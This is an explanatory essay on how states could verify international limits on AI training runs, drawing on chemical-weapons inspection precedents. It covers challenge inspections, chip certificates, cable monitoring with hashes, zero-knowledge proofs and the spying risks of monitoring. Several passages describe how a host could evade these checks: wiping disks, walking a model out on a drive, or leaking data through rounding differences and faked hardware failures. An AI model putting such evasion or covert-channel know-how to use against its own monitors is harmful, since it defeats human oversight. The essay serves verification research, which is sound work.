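According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, states can limit either the total number of operations, or calculations, in a run or the number per second. An inspector can count chips to estimate how fast a site could work, but not what it has done. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ total operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A site with 20,000 chips would reach the limit in about 145 days, while one with 2,000 would need about four years.

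### A challenge inspection of an army data centre

Country A suspects that Country B has trained an undeclared model above the limit at an army data centre. The data hall holds 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers. B says the chips run models that help its analysts read intercepted messages. A demands a challenge inspection, and both countries follow the Convention's timetable.

B learns the location 12 hours before the inspectors land and can then take up to 108 hours to let them in, which gives it up to five days. In that time B could not move a large stock of shells unnoticed, but it could easily move a model. It could send out a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical at the edge of a data centre. B could then overwrite its disks.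 *Memory Wipes*, a report by the engineering company Amodo on its first experiments, says a full wipe takes about 24 hours on a machine with Nvidia's GB200 chips. B could wipe all its machines at once and finish with about four days to spare.

The inspectors reach the fence by hour 36. From there they can map the buildings and see the cooling plant and power lines. If the site draws about 30 megawatts, it could plausibly run 20,000 chips, but the inspectors would need B's agreement to put their own meter on the power supply. They would learn nothing about computation from the air and soil samples that Part X allows.

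Watching the gates would help if B tried to remove the hardware. At roughly 130 kilograms each, 2,500 servers weigh more than 300 tonnes, so B would need lorries, which inspectors could film. But the exit rules in Part X, as given on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, cover vehicles and do not mention cables. They also exempt people leaving the site from inspection, so an officer could walk out with a model on a portable drive.

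Once inside, the team has 84 hours. It can count the servers and ask to open some to check the type of chip. If one server in ten held faster chips than B had declared, a random sample of 50 would have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of those servers. The inspectors could then work out how quickly the site could have reached the limit.

That would sometimes be enough to clear B. If the hall held only 2,000 chips and had opened 18 months earlier, it could not have completed the suspected run by itself. If it held 20,000, the inspectors could say only that B had enough chips for the run.

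Electricity records might help distinguish training, which keeps chips busy for weeks, from serving users, whose demand rises and falls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes such measurements as a useful supplement, but too coarse to show whether a state is complying with most rules. B would also supply the records, and analysts processing intercepted messages day and night could produce much the same pattern as training.

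The inspectors could also interview staff. Hundreds of people usually work on a large model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A government would struggle to make that many people tell the same lie. But an army can pick a small, loyal team, and it needs fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The protections that the Convention allows would do much more damage to this inspection than to a search for nerve gas.

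| What the host may do | Effect at a chemical depot | Effect at the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Inspectors can still examine the shells | Hides project plans and equipment records |
| Shroud computers and other electronics | Hides little that bears on chemical weapons | Hides the chips, unless the host uncovers a sample |
| Log off computers and turn off displays | Hides stock records, but leaves the stock in view | Hides job logs, stored models and training data |
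| Limit sample analysis to yes or no | Still reveals chemicals on the Schedules | No equivalent test is ready |
| Offer random access to part of the site | Gives a good chance of finding a large stock | Gives a good chance of finding extra chips, but not of finding one file |

B would still have to make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. It could show its job logs, but A would know that B had had five days to edit them, so even an innocent B could not prove that its logs were genuine.

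The inspection would be much more useful if the countries also had to declare every cluster of more than, say, 5,000 chips. Inspectors who found 20,000 chips at an undeclared site could then prove a violation just by counting them, without having to work out what the chips had been used for.

At declared sites, monitoring would have to start before anyone became suspicious, as it did at the chemical destruction plants.

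### A yes-or-no test for computation

The Convention's yes-or-no sample test reveals one fact and keeps other information secret. Nuclear arms control researchers have built devices that work similarly. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites one called CIVET. It measures the radiation from a warhead, analyses the data on simple hardware that both sides can examine, and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go".

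An equivalent for AI would check the host's models and records, then report only whether the chips had done what the host declared. Lawfare explains the principle, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and gives the other party a verifiable result.

#### Certificates from the chips

One option is for chips to sign certificates stating which code and data they used to train a model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes secure devices that could confirm that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing its exact technical parameters or test results. These devices could not provide information about data centres where they were not installed.

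A chip has access to everything it computes, so this method could in principle leave the least room for error. But a government would have to trust a certificate from hardware that its rival operates and may have designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds the security record of such features mixed at best. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

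#### Recording what goes in and out

Cankaya and colleagues would leave the chips alone and monitor the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. Together with Cankaya's working paper, their design works as follows:

1. A device on each cable computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The device sends A only the hashes. A glass splitter gives B a copy of the same signal, so B can check that nothing else is leaving.
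3. B stores the original traffic.
4. A later picks some hashes at random, and B has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer room at the site.
5. Computers trusted by each side separately repeat the work and check it against B's declaration. They release a result only if they agree.

Both countries have to trust a piece of glass, which they can examine under a microscope, rather than each other's processors. A needs to check very little of the traffic. If B had misreported one record in a thousand, A would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record with 3,200 random checks, however large the data centre.

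The main weakness is in the models' answers. Rounding in the chips can make a model's answers differ slightly when it repeats the same task, and B could hide a message in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the models repeat their answers exactly would prevent most of this leakage. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition for a small, four-billion-parameter model, using software that the working paper describes as an unoptimised proof of concept.

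B could also pretend that hardware had failed and use the timing of each interruption as a signal. On the same 200,000-chip cluster, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, which is far too slow to get a model out. But a map coordinate accurate to ten metres takes fewer than 50 bits, so an army that only wanted a list of targets from a secret model could get about twenty a day. Monitoring the cables is therefore better at stopping a government from moving a secret model off the site than at stopping its army from using one there.

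The design also assumes that the monitored cables are the only way data can leave, so someone has to watch the doors, check the wiring and scan for hidden radio transmitters. At a military site, the method reduces what inspectors learn from the computers but requires foreign personnel, or at least foreign sensors, to remain around them permanently.

#### Mathematical proofs, power meters and memory wipes

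A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It could replace the sealed room, so no computer that A controlled would handle B's data. The obstacle is that these proofs are slow to produce. Cankaya cites an experiment in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. Without the proof, an ordinary chip processes that much text in about a second or less.

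Random checking makes the computing time more manageable. At 803 seconds each, 3,000 checks would take one chip about four weeks, or a hundred chips about seven hours. However, the largest models are far bigger than the one in the experiment, and the method does not yet reproduce the exact rounding of real AI chips.

Power meters are simpler. Inspectors could use a site's electricity consumption to estimate how much computing it had done, then compare the estimate with what the host declared. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of no more than 10 per cent error for such estimates. In a hall with 20,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 2,000 chips, which would need four years to reach the limit in the example. In a hall with 200,000 chips, it could hide the work of 20,000, which would need only five months.

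Memory wipes could back up the other methods. An inspector has the host fill a machine's memory with random data, then checks random parts of it to confirm that no room is left for a hidden model. Amodo estimates that this would take about 43 minutes for a GB200 machine, excluding its disks. Including the disks would take a full day, the same amount of time B could have to destroy evidence, so frequent complete wipes would take up a lot of machine time.

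#### How mature are the methods?

Inspectors could use the simplest methods now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers interviews and whistleblower programmes nearly ready, though their reliability is uncertain. It expects that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

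Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and conclude that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Both assessments can be right, because a rule on how many chips a country owns is much easier to check than a rule on what the chips do.

Researchers have tested some parts of the cable-monitoring system, but the complete system is still a design. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled 39 megabits a second, less than a thousandth of a typical link's capacity. They note that others have built similar equipment that runs at full speed, and think a small demonstration would take a few engineers a few months. Lucid Computing plans an 18-month project in which one team builds monitoring equipment and another tries to break it. This kind of testing is among the least developed parts of the field.

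The field is also very small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties as the first of its kind. About 40 people attended. They mostly agreed on what to build first, but found almost no researchers in China working on treaty verification. That matters because Chinese officials are unlikely to trust a device that only Americans and Europeans have tried to break.

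### Letting data start the inspection

No government has ever requested a chemical challenge inspection, partly because a request is a public accusation. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén and colleagues try to remove the need for an accuser. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and propose a new organisation with three layers:

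- a global network that continuously monitors electricity grids, chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud services and data that operators volunteer;
- on-site inspections, either routine or in response to an anomaly or a member's request;
- a right of challenge inspection that unusual computing activity triggers automatically.

In the paper's data, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The paper's proposed system therefore relies mainly on remote monitoring, and inspectors investigate what it detects.

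Triggering inspections automatically would spare governments the embarrassment of accusing a rival and would protect their intelligence sources. But some alarms would be false. If the network checked 500 large data centres each week and was wrong 1 per cent of the time, it would trigger five needless inspections a week. In a 2002 exercise, the OPCW had trouble flying 30 inspectors to a single site. Someone would have to decide which alarms to act on, and governments would then argue about the ones that were ignored.

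The triggers would also work worst at military sites. A classified network sells no public cloud services, its operators are unlikely to volunteer data, and a base can generate its own electricity, so chip shipments would be the main trigger left. A draft treaty published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, offers a compromise. Under its Article X, a challenge inspection can start from either a member's request or the inspectorate's own analysis of information, including whistleblower reports.

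The precedents also vary with the number of countries involved. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which describes the same data, reports that states in two-party agreements inspect each other 95 per cent of the time, and that challenge inspections are concentrated in multilateral organisations. If the United States and China made an agreement alone, precedent suggests that their officials would inspect each other's military sites. Each side would then have more reason to worry about spying than if an organisation like the OPCW did the inspecting.

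Staffing would be another problem. OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring 50 engineers at $1 million each would cost about half the OPCW's annual budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also advise an AI inspectorate to learn from the OPCW, which loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years.

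The rules would also become outdated faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put AI's cycle of change at 6 to 24 months, whereas the first additions to the chemical Schedules took effect 23 years after the treaty did. Members of an AI agreement could allow a technical committee to update the limits and inspection methods without a new treaty, but a government might hesitate to let the committee change what foreign inspectors may examine at its bases.

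### Better monitoring as better spying

Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, agrees that large training runs are relatively visible, but is mainly concerned about what else monitoring would reveal. In the example, A would learn how many chips B's army has at the site and how much power they use. More detailed monitoring could show how quickly B could mobilise its computers in a crisis and where the bottlenecks are.

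Even a series of routine reports could reveal a lot about B's work. Suppose B's devices regularly confirm that no undeclared run has taken place. The timing of the reports might indicate when B runs experiments, and gaps might show how often its equipment fails. A could combine this with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases to estimate when B's next model will be ready. AI makes such inferences easier, so the software that helps A detect cheating also helps it spy. B has to worry about future software too, because A can store the reports and analyse them again years later.

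Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. B restricts its data because it fears spying, which leaves A less certain that B is complying. Opponents of the agreement in A then use the uncertainty to demand more access, which increases B's fear. Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, not scientific calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

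The chemical negotiations only partly fit this pattern. In 1997 the Senate rejected a condition on detecting violations that was the sort of impossible standard Daley has in mind. But the American retreat of 1991 shows that fear of spying can also lead a government to accept a lower standard of proof, and an agreement may survive if both governments have enough to hide.

Daley's remedy is a requirement called "filterability", under which a monitoring system must separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore other secrets would not be enough. Before an agreement took effect, technical experts would have to test what information each device leaked, including after repeated queries and when its output was combined with other data.

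The glass splitter in the cable-monitoring design meets part of this requirement, because B sees every signal that the device sends to A. But B cannot control what A works out by comparing those signals with satellite images. Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but thinks no one has shown that any system could achieve filterability against a hostile state.

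Daley also stresses timing. A system that detects a forbidden run after the host has trained and copied the model still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning. A was in this position in the example, and to get a warning it would need checks during training and a challenge procedure much faster than the Convention's five days.

### Other parts of the chemical system

Countries could copy chemical declarations almost directly. Each would list its large data centres, with their coordinates, power supply and the number and type of chips, then report each planned run. There is a precedent for revealing military sites, though governments may dislike doing so: the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Inspectors could check the lists by tracing random samples of chips from the factory onwards. The material balance used for chemicals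 would also work for chips, because nobody can copy a chip. The millions of chips that companies have already sold would be harder to trace.

Cryptography allows an improvement on chemical inspections. On the day B saved a new version of a model, it could send A a hash of the file. The hash would reveal nothing about the model, but B could not later pass off an altered version as the original. If B had been doing this before A became suspicious, its records would be much more convincing than logs it could have edited.

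*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends against placing AI data centres at sensitive military sites, because inspections there could expose other information. A separate training site would work like the fenced chemical area at Pueblo. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests starting with a system that monitors only the compute used for military AI development. Armies would then have to keep AI development separate from their other work, which would be inconvenient if they used the same chips for training and daily operations.

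An agreement that did more than provide warning could reduce chips in stages, as the Convention did with weapons, but the reductions would have to be measured in computing power. If a country scrapped 20 per cent of its chips and replaced the rest with chips twice as fast, its capacity would rise by 60 per cent. An AI agreement would therefore need a ban on upgrades, like the freeze on chemical stockpiles.

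The Convention's confidentiality rules would also be useful. After a challenge inspection, the host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Secretariat protects the detailed evidence, and inspectors may not keep irrelevant material. These rules limit what an honest inspectorate passes on but offer little protection against an inspector who secretly works for a rival, so Daley wants technical safeguards as well.

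| Part of the system | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Declarations of sites, chips and large runs | Agreement |
| Counting chips on site and watching the gates | Agreement, trained staff and faster access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Agreement |
| Separate sites for military training runs | Agreement and new buildings |
| Staged reductions in computing power | Agreement on how to measure it |
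| Tracing chips from the factory | Agreement, and a way to find chips already sold |
| Rules on confidential information | Agreement, plus new technology to prevent leaks |
| Checking what chips computed without seeing the work | New technology |
| Proving that no hidden copy of a model exists anywhere | No known method |

Governments can start before the technology is finished. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if political support appears. Daley points to the scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He suggests that work on AI could begin with separate national exercises. Britain's practice inspections of the late 1980s are a model for these. An army could have one team hide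 a training run in its own data centre and another try to find it, without a treaty or a rival's permission.
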